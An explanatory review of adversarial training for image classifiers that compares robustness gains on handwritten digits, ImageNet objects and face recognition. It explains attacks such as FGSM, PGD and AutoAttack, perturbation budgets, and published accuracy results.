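# Why adversarial training gains differ between handwritten digits, objects and faces

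## What is adversarial training, and how is its gain measured?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier using pictures altered to fool it. The classifier is usually a neural network, which is a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a picture's pixel values and computes a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a large set of labelled pictures. These networks do well on new pictures, but a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered in this way. Adversarial training includes such examples, with their correct labels, among the pictures the network learns from.

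How much adversarial training helps has depended on the type of image. Networks that read handwritten digits became far more robust early on. Progress on recognizing objects in ordinary photographs took years of larger models and more data, and results on faces are mixed. Researchers measured these gains with different attacks, on images of very different sizes and, for faces, often on a different task, so comparing them requires care.

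### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Croce and Hein (2020) formally define an adversarial example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Given a picture x that the network classifies correctly, a second picture z is an adversarial example for x if the network assigns z to another class, the distance between x and z is at most ε, and every pixel of z has a legal value. The number ε is the perturbation budget.

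This definition assumes that a picture changed by no more than a small ε still looks the same to a person, without having anyone check. The assumption fails when ε is large enough. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half of the brightness range can turn any picture a uniform grey, which no classifier can identify correctly.

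Two ways of measuring the distance are common. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

Computers usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many papers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget for small colour photographs is 8 levels, or 8/255 = 0.031, so an attacker can change a pixel with the value 100 (0.392) to anything from 92 to 108 (0.361 to 0.424). The usual budget for handwritten digits is 0.3, or 76.5 levels, which lets the same pixel go anywhere from 23.5 to 176.5 (0.092 to 0.692). A pixel that starts at 250 can rise by only 5 under either budget, because 255 is the maximum. Papers often don't state the scale, so "ε = 8" in one and "ε = 0.031" in another can be the same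 budget.

An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all of a picture's values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and a common ℓ2 budget for such pictures is 0.5 on the 0–1 scale. The attacker can use it all to move one value by half the range, or spread it evenly and move every value by 0.009, a little over two levels. Moving every value by the full 8 levels that the ℓ∞ budget allows gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The two budgets therefore describe different attackers, and converting between them requires the size of the picture.

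### The min-max objective

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with a second layer inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

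Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the weights, δ the change to the picture, L the loss, and 𝔼 the average over the data 𝒟.

The inner maximum in the expression is the attack, which keeps the weights fixed and searches within the budget for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the weight update, which keeps the altered pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The attack then has to run again, because the old changes may no longer be the worst ones for the new weights.

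If the inner maximum is small enough for a given picture, no permitted change can fool the network on it. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a search may stop at a low one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that a search guided by gradients gets close to the worst case, but granted that a rare, much higher peak could still exist.

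The justification for the weight update is also part theory and part observation. Danskin's theorem implies that lowering the loss at the worst-case picture also lowers the whole objective. Its assumptions do not quite hold here, because the networks' loss has kinks and the attacks only approximate the worst case. In the experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

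An attack needs to know which way to push each pixel. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture supplies this: for every pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

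The attack uses only the sign of the gradient. With a budget of 8, a pixel at 100 goes to 108 if a brighter pixel raises the loss and to 92 if a darker one does. This single step is the worst possible change for a linear model, but it only approximates the worst change for a deep network, and the approximation is poor wherever the loss curves within the budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

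$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget or the legal range to the nearest permitted value. For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels under a budget of 8, starting from a random point within the budget. Suppose our pixel, originally 100, starts at 97 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The pixel moves through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108, where it stays. If the gradient had changed sign along the way, later steps would have lowered the pixel's value, a correction FGSM cannot make. The ℓ2 version divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and its projection shrinks the total change whenever the length of that change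 exceeds the budget.

The choice of attack matters in training as well as in testing. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to classify those examples correctly but had no robustness against PGD.

Even PGD can overestimate a network's robustness. Its result depends on the step size, and it can fail on a network that is extremely confident. When the score of the correct class is much larger than the others, the gradient of cross-entropy, the standard loss, becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack can no longer use it to decide how to change the image. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published network whose gradients had vanished at almost every pixel. When they divided all its scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, the measured robustness dropped.

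AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that stays the same when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to a picture that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every network, so the designers of a defence cannot test it with a badly tuned attack, even by accident.

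Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for 48 of them, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. One network classified 89% of the pictures correctly under the attack used in its own paper and none under AutoAttack. AutoAttack has since become the usual standard, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, relies on it. The robust accuracy it measures is still an upper estimate, because a stronger attack could find adversarial examples that AutoAttack's four attacks miss.

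### Retraining on a fixed set and online adversarial training

Two procedures have been called adversarial training. In the simpler one, retraining on a fixed set, the researcher makes adversarial examples once, adds them to the training data and trains the network again. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) tried this in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, using small colour photographs and DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. They added 50,000 adversarial pictures to the 50,000 ordinary ones. The retrained network classified 90.13% of adversarial test pictures correctly, but when they ran DeepFool afresh against it, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as before retraining.

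For an attacker who can study the new network, the second figure is more accurate than the first, which makes the training look highly successful. But the second makes the training look like a total failure, which is somewhat too harsh. DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so its success rate alone doesn't show whether it needed larger changes after the training.

Online adversarial training makes new adversarial examples against the current network at every step. The program draws a small batch of training pictures, attacks them using the current weights, computes the loss on the results and updates the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues already used this method in 2014, with a loss that gave equal weight to the clean pictures and their FGSM versions. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples alone. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024),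 also presents the online loop as the general form of adversarial training, and the term now refers to this loop by default. An attack with seven steps needs seven extra gradient computations per batch, so training takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits in grey on a plain background. CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and researchers often use it as an intermediate step between digits and full-sized photographs. ImageNet is a very large collection of web photographs. Robustness studies use the subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which has 1,000 classes and one correct label per picture.

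Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) give the sizes of the face test collections below in *RobFR*, a benchmark of robustness in face recognition. They detected and aligned each face, then cropped it to 112 by 112 pixels. The figures for VGGFace come from *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019).

| Dataset | Usual picture size | Classes or people | Number of pictures |
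|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10 digits | 60,000 training, 10,000 test |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 10 classes | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| ImageNet (2012 challenge) | resized, often to 256×256, colour | 1,000 classes | 1.43 million, most of them for training |
| VGGFace | 224×224, colour | 2,622 people | 2.6 million |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | 112×112 crops | 5,749 people | 13,233, with 6,000 test pairs |
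| YouTube Faces | 112×112 crops | 1,595 people | 3,424 videos, with 5,000 test pairs |
| CFP-FP (frontal and profile views) | 112×112 crops | 500 people | 14 per person |
| MegaFace | 112×112 crops | 690,000 people | 1 million |

An attacker can alter 784 values in an MNIST digit and 196,608 in a 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet picture. The labels also differ in quality. ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, and *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) notes that even a person would struggle to come near a perfect score.

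Some published results use only part of a dataset. Wu and colleagues picked ten people from VGGFace, which gave them 3,178 training and 470 test pictures, so each test picture changes the measured accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way when robust accuracy is near 30%.

### Two forms of face recognition

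Face recognition can mean naming one person from a fixed list, which is the same task as classifying objects, with people as the classes. The attacks described above therefore apply without change. Wu and colleagues took a network built to tell 2,622 people apart, replaced its final layers with new ones that had ten outputs, and trained it on their ten people.

Face verification asks something else: do two photographs show the same person? The people need not have appeared in the training data, so the network cannot have a class for each of them. Instead it turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that works as coordinates, and the system compares the two embeddings. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues every embedding f(x) has length 1, and the decision is

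$$\text{same person if}\quad \|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2^2 < \tau$$

where τ is the threshold. This squared distance runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. Some papers use cosine similarity instead, which carries the same information, since the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. The threshold of 1.432 that Yang and colleagues set for ArcFace, a widely used face network, therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.284, and any pair more similar than that passes as one person. There is also a form of identification built on embeddings, which *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) describes: the system compares a new face with a gallery of stored ones and returns the most similar.

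Verification can make two kinds of error, and there is an attack to cause each. In a dodging attack, the two photographs show the same person, and the attacker alters one to push the embeddings apart until their distance passes the threshold, perhaps to escape surveillance. In an impersonation attack, the photographs show different people, and the attacker pulls the embeddings together until the system accepts them as the same person, for example to unlock somebody else's account. Both attacks can use FGSM or PGD, with the distance between embeddings in place of the classification loss.

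Digit and object classification have no such threshold, and changing it can change the results even if the network stays the same. A more lenient threshold makes dodging harder and impersonation easier. Yang and colleagues gave each network the threshold that worked best on LFW. Another convention fixes the false-accept rate, the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, often at 1%. A threshold set this way for one kind of image can be wrong for another. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined tools that alter people's own photographs to hide them from face recognition, and found that most evaluations had copied the same four thresholds from earlier work. On aligned crops, these thresholds kept false accepts near the intended 1%. On whole photographs, which many of the evaluations used, they accepted 2.3% to 5.4% of different-person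 pairs, which made dodging look harder and impersonation look easier than they were.

Adversarial training also suits verification less well, because the attacks in training and testing have different goals. Yang and colleagues trained their networks to name the people in a training collection, CASIA-WebFace, and the inner attack raised the loss on that naming task. At test time, the attacker instead changed the distance between two embeddings, usually of people the network had never seen. For digits, objects and fixed lists of people, the two attacks have the same goal.

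### Gain and cost

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, R(ε), is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack may alter each picture within the budget ε. Pictures that the network already gets wrong count as wrong, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Writing A for clean accuracy, the gain from adversarial training and its cost are

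$$\text{gain}(\varepsilon) = R_{\text{after}}(\varepsilon) - R_{\text{before}}(\varepsilon), \qquad \text{cost} = A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}$$

both in percentage points and on the same test pictures. "The same attack" means the same procedure with the same budget and number of steps, run separately against each network. Reusing the pictures that fooled the old network would repeat the flattering 90% in the experiment by Thakur and colleagues.

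A weak attack can make adversarial training look better or worse than it is, as results from Wu and colleagues' network for recognizing ten people show. Adversarial training with a budget raised in stages to 8 levels lowered the network's clean accuracy from 98.94% to 96.17%. Under PGD with a budget of 4 levels, the gain over the standard network, which had no adversarial training, was 76 points when the attack took 7 steps and 87 points when it took 20, because the longer attack lowered the standard network's accuracy far more. With a budget of 16 levels, going from 7 steps to 20 cut the gain from 31 points to 10, because the standard network's accuracy was already zero and only the adversarially trained network's could fall further.

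A gain is also specific to the budget ε at which it is measured, and two networks can swap ranks at a different budget. For this reason, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Adversarial Frontiers* that researchers report the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. When they moved the budget away from RobustBench's reference value under the ℓ∞ norm, all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places in the ranking.

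Face verification papers often use other measures. Yang and colleagues report the attack success rate, which is the share of pairs that the system judges wrongly after the attack. Subtracting it from 100% gives robust accuracy. For their defended networks, they report the median smallest perturbation, which is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the pairs. A median of 10 levels means that robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 10, but it does not give the accuracy at any other budget.

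## How much does adversarial training help on handwritten digits?

Adversarial training had its first clear success on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues trained a small network that still classifies about 88% of test digits correctly at ε = 0.3, after years of attempts to break it. An ordinary network gets almost none right under the same attacks. Much of this gain depends on the digits' pixels being nearly all black or white.

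### Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3

The network has two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. The first has 32 filters and the second has 64. After each layer, the network keeps only the highest value in every 2-by-2 block, and another layer of 1,024 units combines the results. During training, Mądry and colleagues attacked every batch with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, starting from a random point within the budget of 0.3.

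With ordinary training, this network classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM. Adversarial training changed clean accuracy very little, and the robust accuracy depended on how hard the attack searched:

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, with a loss that compares class scores | 94.0% |
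| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps, aimed at a chosen wrong class | 92.7% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
| Best attack made on a different network | 95.4% |

A restart runs the attack again from another random point, and the attack succeeds if any run does. Restarts matter here because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the budget allows a range 0.6 wide. A run that starts near one end of that range can't reach the other.

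The FGSM figure of 6.4% overstates the ordinary network's robustness. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested a comparable network with stronger attacks, and its accuracy at ε = 0.3 fell to zero. Adversarial training therefore raises accuracy under attack by close to 90 percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

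Adversarial training worked only when the network was large enough. Mądry and colleagues started with 2 and 4 filters in the two convolutional layers and kept doubling those numbers. Networks that were too small could learn to read digits through ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every picture.

### Later attacks and newer networks

In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack a second copy of the network. They kept its weights secret until October 2017, and the best attack without access to them reduced accuracy to 92.76%. Once the weights were public, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts reduced accuracy to 89.62%. New attacks lowered it to 88.79% in 2018, 88.06% in 2019 and 88.00% in August 2021. This further drop of 1.6 points is very small by the standards of the field. The challenge closed in 2022.

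AutoAttack lowers the same network's accuracy to 88.50%. Nearly all of its success comes from Square Attack, a random search that ignores gradients, which lowers accuracy to 88.56% on its own. The two versions of PGD lower it only to 90.57%. Croce and Hein found that Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on most of their MNIST networks, whereas a gradient attack was usually strongest on colour photographs.

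Other training methods have since done better on digits. The most robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its designers used certified training, which trains a network so that a program can afterwards prove that no permitted change alters its answer. The network's certified accuracy, the share of test pictures with such a proof, was 93.32%. Its robust accuracy must be at least that high, whereas the AutoAttack result could overestimate it.

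Many certified methods rely on interval bound propagation (IBP). At ε = 0.3, an attacker can change a pixel with the value 0.1 to anything from 0 to 0.4. IBP passes such ranges through the network layer by layer to bound how low the correct class's score could fall and how high the others could rise. Training then lowers the loss for that worst case. The resulting ranges are wider than an attacker can achieve, so IBP alone tends to reduce clean accuracy.

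Recent methods combine IBP with adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a teacher network adversarially, then trained a second network on adversarial examples to match the teacher's answers on the clean pictures, while also lowering the IBP loss. This gave the best certified accuracy so far on several standard benchmarks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a careful retuning of several such methods. On small colour photographs, the newer ones brought clear improvements at small budgets, but progress since the first IBP methods has been marginal at larger budgets.

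### Thresholds in the first layer

The 2017 network is small enough to inspect. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of these had a single weight other than zero. Such a filter can't detect an edge or a stroke, because it looks at one pixel at a time. Together with the step that follows it, it computes

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

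where x is the pixel value, α and β are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output stays at zero until the pixel is brighter than β/α. If this threshold is 0.5, a pixel at 0.1 gives zero, and it still gives zero after an attacker raises it by 0.3 to 0.4. The change never reaches the second layer.

Two training runs gave similar results. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) compared the public and secret copies, which had started from different random weights. The three remaining weights were 1.34, 0.86 and 0.60 in one copy and 1.26, 0.80 and 0.52 in the other.

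Thresholds are also a likely reason Square Attack succeeds. When a pixel lies below every threshold, its gradient is zero, so PGD cannot detect that a larger change might matter.

### Rounding as a defence

If thresholds account for most of the robustness, an ordinary network with rounded inputs should be robust too. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested this in an appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They found that over 80% of pixels in an average MNIST picture are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1. At ε = 0.3, a pixel at 0.1 can rise to 0.4, which still rounds to 0, and a white pixel can fall from 1 to 0.7, which still rounds to 1. A grey pixel at 0.3 can rise to 0.6 and flip, but only pixels in that middle 6%, about 47 out of 784, can flip.

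Tramèr and colleagues rounded the inputs to a network trained without adversarial examples. The network then kept at least 88.6% accuracy under an attack with repeated gradient steps, about the same as the adversarially trained network.

That comparison overstates how robust rounding makes a network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so gradient attacks get little useful information. Schott and colleagues tested a network with rounded inputs against many attacks, including some that estimate gradients and some that don't use them, and its accuracy at ε = 0.3 fell to 64%. The adversarially trained network kept 88% in the same tests. Rounding without adversarial training can therefore produce most, but not all, of the gain on MNIST.

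Mądry and colleagues had less success when they built the features of their robust network into another one by hand and trained it normally. PGD fooled it on every test picture. This may be because their thresholds, unlike rounding, don't remove small changes to white pixels. With a threshold of 0.5 and α = 1, lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 cuts the filter's output from 0.5 to 0.2, whereas rounding would return the pixel to 1. The later layers still have to cope with weakened strokes, which those in the robust network apparently learned to do through adversarial training.

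### Changes outside the trained budget

The defence relies on thresholds, so it fails once a change is large enough to cross them. Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply just above ε = 0.3. In tests by Schott and colleagues, half of the digits had an adversarial example within 0.34. Accuracy thus fell from 88% at ε = 0.3 to 50% at 0.34, a difference of about ten brightness levels.

An attacker who changes a few pixels a lot does even better. Schott and colleagues measured this with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and with an ℓ0 budget of 12, which lets the attacker change any 12 pixels by any amount. The median is the size of change that fools a network on half of the digits.

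| Budget | Ordinary network | Rounded inputs | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0% (median 0.08) | 64% (median 0.34) | 88% (median 0.34) |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8% (median 1.1) | 3% (median 0.9) | 35% (median 1.4) |
| ℓ0, 12 pixels | 19% (median 9 pixels) | 38% (median 11 pixels) | 0% (median 4 pixels) |

Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 8.4, and the adversarially trained network withstands most such changes. But a change of length 1.4, concentrated in fewer pixels, can fool it on half of the digits. Against changes to single pixels, it does worse than an ordinary network. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already questioned the ℓ∞ limit, using an attack that keeps the sum of all the changes small instead of the largest change.

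Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained network with PGD and reported good accuracy even against perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.5. When Schott and colleagues tested it at a length of 1.5, accuracy was 88% under a similar gradient attack but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's answers. The early ℓ2 result was good mostly because PGD failed to find perturbations that fool the network.

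Galloway and colleagues designed a simpler test with the thresholds in mind. They added the same constant to every pixel, which mainly turns the black background grey, and clipped values outside the valid range. Offsets of up to 0.3 are within the limit used in training, so the network still classifies these images well. Beyond that limit, its accuracy fell at much smaller offsets than an ordinary network's, although people can easily read a digit on an evenly grey background. Once the background passes a filter's threshold, that filter responds almost everywhere in the image.

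Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running an ordinary attack at ε = 0.3. Rotation alone caused less than 5% error. Adding the attack cut accuracy to 65% for both the adversarially trained network and the one with rounded inputs, and flipping five random pixels as well cut it to below 50% for both. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, count these results among the cases where the defended network does worse than an undefended one. Their claim is right for the constant offset but very doubtful for the rotated digits, because an ordinary network scores about zero under such an attack even when the digits are upright.

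The network is also confident about pictures that contain no digit. Galloway and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it for 100 steps towards each class in turn. Both adversarially trained copies classified the resulting images as digits with 100% confidence, though a 3, a 4 and a 7 were almost recognizable among the images made using one copy.

### Changes that alter the true class

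All of these attacks leave the digit readable and try to change the network's prediction. An attacker can also do the reverse, editing a 3 until people read it as an 8 while the network still classifies it as a 3. Thresholding makes this easier because a grey stroke at 0.45 is plain to a person but rounds to black. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contains digits altered in this way, with no pixel changed by more than about 0.5. People gave the altered digits new labels, but thresholding made them identical to the originals, so a network that thresholds its inputs had to classify both the same way.

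Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tested whether training can fix this. They trained the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues on 500 class-changing pictures that an algorithm made and ten people labelled, then tested it on 100 pictures that people had edited by hand.

| Training | Clean digits | PGD, ε = 0.3 | Class-changing edits |
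|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| PGD examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD examples, then class-changing edits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on PGD examples lowered accuracy on the edited digits by 22 points. Training on PGD examples and edited digits together recovered 13 of those points but reduced robustness to PGD by 10 points. Adding the edited digits only after PGD training worked badly because the network lost much of what it had learned about PGD.

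The direction of this trade-off is believable, since a network that ignores larger changes will also ignore some that matter. The exact sizes are less certain, because each robustness test used only 100 pictures and a score can easily be off by eight or ten points. Results also varied during training. The combined method scored 87% and 76% at one point, but choosing the best point by its test score would make the method look better than it is.

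### From digits to photographs

The MNIST gain is real, and it is good evidence that online adversarial training can find a robust solution when a simple one exists, because the network learned to use thresholds without being programmed to. But the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much the same method will help on images where thresholds don't work.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that an MNIST network needed far fewer training digits to become robust when its first layer was replaced with fixed thresholds. At ε = 0.1, even ordinary training with this layer came close to the best results of the time. Thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. In a colour photograph, intermediate values carry much of the information, and pushing them to 0 or 1 would destroy it.

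MNIST networks are also harder to attack even without adversarial training. An attacker can't make a black pixel darker or a white one brighter, so most pixels can change in only one direction. In experiments on 500 test digits, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that fooling a network took much larger changes on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The search for attacks found fewer than 30 independent directions for over 95% of the digits, but more than 50 for every CIFAR-10 picture. The researchers think the pixel limits probably explain why the search was so much harder on digits. Adversarial training still increased the size of the changes needed on MNIST, so the limits can't account for the whole gain. Smoothing the digits so that more of their pixels are grey would be one way to test how much of the gain depends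 on black and white pixels.

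## How much does it help on ImageNet-scale object classification?

Adversarial training now gives the best ImageNet classifiers a robust accuracy of about 71%, compared with zero for ordinary training. Reaching that figure took nine years from the first attempt, in 2016, which stopped only weak attacks. A typical robust network in 2019 reached 29%. The usual perturbation budget on ImageNet is ε = 4/255, or 4 brightness levels, far smaller than the 76.5 levels used on MNIST. Robust accuracies below are for this ImageNet budget and AutoAttack unless stated otherwise.

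### One-step training in 2016

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, using 50 machines to train Inception v3, a convolutional network with about 24 million weights. They replaced half the pictures in each batch of 32 with adversarial examples. Their attack altered each picture in a single step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They avoided the standard fast gradient sign method because it uses the true label, which a network can learn to infer from the altered pixels. The limit on how much each pixel could change varied at random from picture to picture, up to 16 intensity levels.

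Against the same one-step attack at ε = 4/255, adversarial training raised accuracy from 27.2% to 74.0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points. But when the attack took five small steps towards the least likely class within the same budget, accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 7.5%. Against repeated FGSM steps, the adversarially trained network scored 25.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 28.1%.

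Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, which took much more computing, lowered clean accuracy and didn't make the network robust. A ResNet-50, which has about as many weights as Inception v3, later reached 29% accuracy under AutoAttack, so network size can't have been the main obstacle, although Kurakin and colleagues had suspected that the task needed much larger networks.

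Later researchers made one-step training work better, but it remains a compromise. A ResNet-50 from *Fast is better than free* (2020) has 26.2% robust accuracy. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest network, XCiT-L12, was less robust to a version of PGD than the medium-sized one after one-step training. With two attack steps in training, the larger network was more robust. *SORA* (2026) reports 18.56% robust accuracy and 57.26% clean accuracy for a recent one-step method, using a small network, 100 ImageNet classes and the larger budget of 8/255.

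### Multi-step training from 2018 to 2023

Kannan and colleagues were the first to run PGD training on ImageNet at full scale (*Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Because every attack step adds computation, they spread the work over 53 machines, including three spares, and processed 1,600 images per batch.

Kannan and colleagues also added a loss term that rewarded the network for giving a clean picture and its adversarial version similar scores. This seemed to set a record for robustness on ImageNet. But according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), other researchers broke the defence simply by running PGD for more steps.

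The results that have held up are easier to follow in the *RobustBench* list by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. The last row below comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), whose network is not in that list.

| Network | Year | Weights | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | – | 26 million | ImageNet | 76.5% | 0.0% |
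| ResNet-50 | 2019 | 26 million | ImageNet | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2020 | 69 million | ImageNet | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 104 million | ImageNet | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| Swin-L | 2023 | 197 million | ImageNet | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 2024 | 1,013 million | ImageNet and 1.3 billion web pictures | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The later networks had higher clean accuracy as well as higher robust accuracy. The table can't show whether larger networks or better training methods were responsible, because researchers changed both over the same period.

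### Training recipes

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, separated the effects of some of these changes by adding them one at a time to small networks. They compared ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network, with the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into square patches and learns which patches to combine. They also tried replacing the patch-cutting step with a few convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem. The figures are robust accuracies.

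| Training, with each change added to the last | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary trained network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

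An epoch is one pass through the training set. Augmentation randomly alters training pictures so that the network rarely trains on the same one twice. Basic augmentation here is only random cropping. Heavy augmentation also distorts colours and shapes, erases patches, and blends pictures or pastes parts of one into another.

Starting from an ordinary trained network, known as pretraining, helped every design by 4.5 to 10 points. An ordinary network isn't robust, but it already classifies clean pictures well, which helps adversarial training through its difficult first stages. Pretraining also takes fairly little compute. Singh and colleagues used two attack steps, so an adversarial epoch took about three times as much compute as an ordinary one. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K collection brought no further benefit.

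Heavy augmentation added about five points to the ConvNeXts and nothing to the transformers, at least over 50 epochs. It also depended on pretraining, since a ConvNeXt that started from random weights failed to train with it. The longer schedule helped all four networks, by 2 to 5 points, but took six times as much computing. The stem added almost no computation and helped most against attacks that were not used in training. With the basic recipe, it raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under an ℓ2 attack from 28.9% to 40.2% but barely changed its ℓ∞ accuracy.

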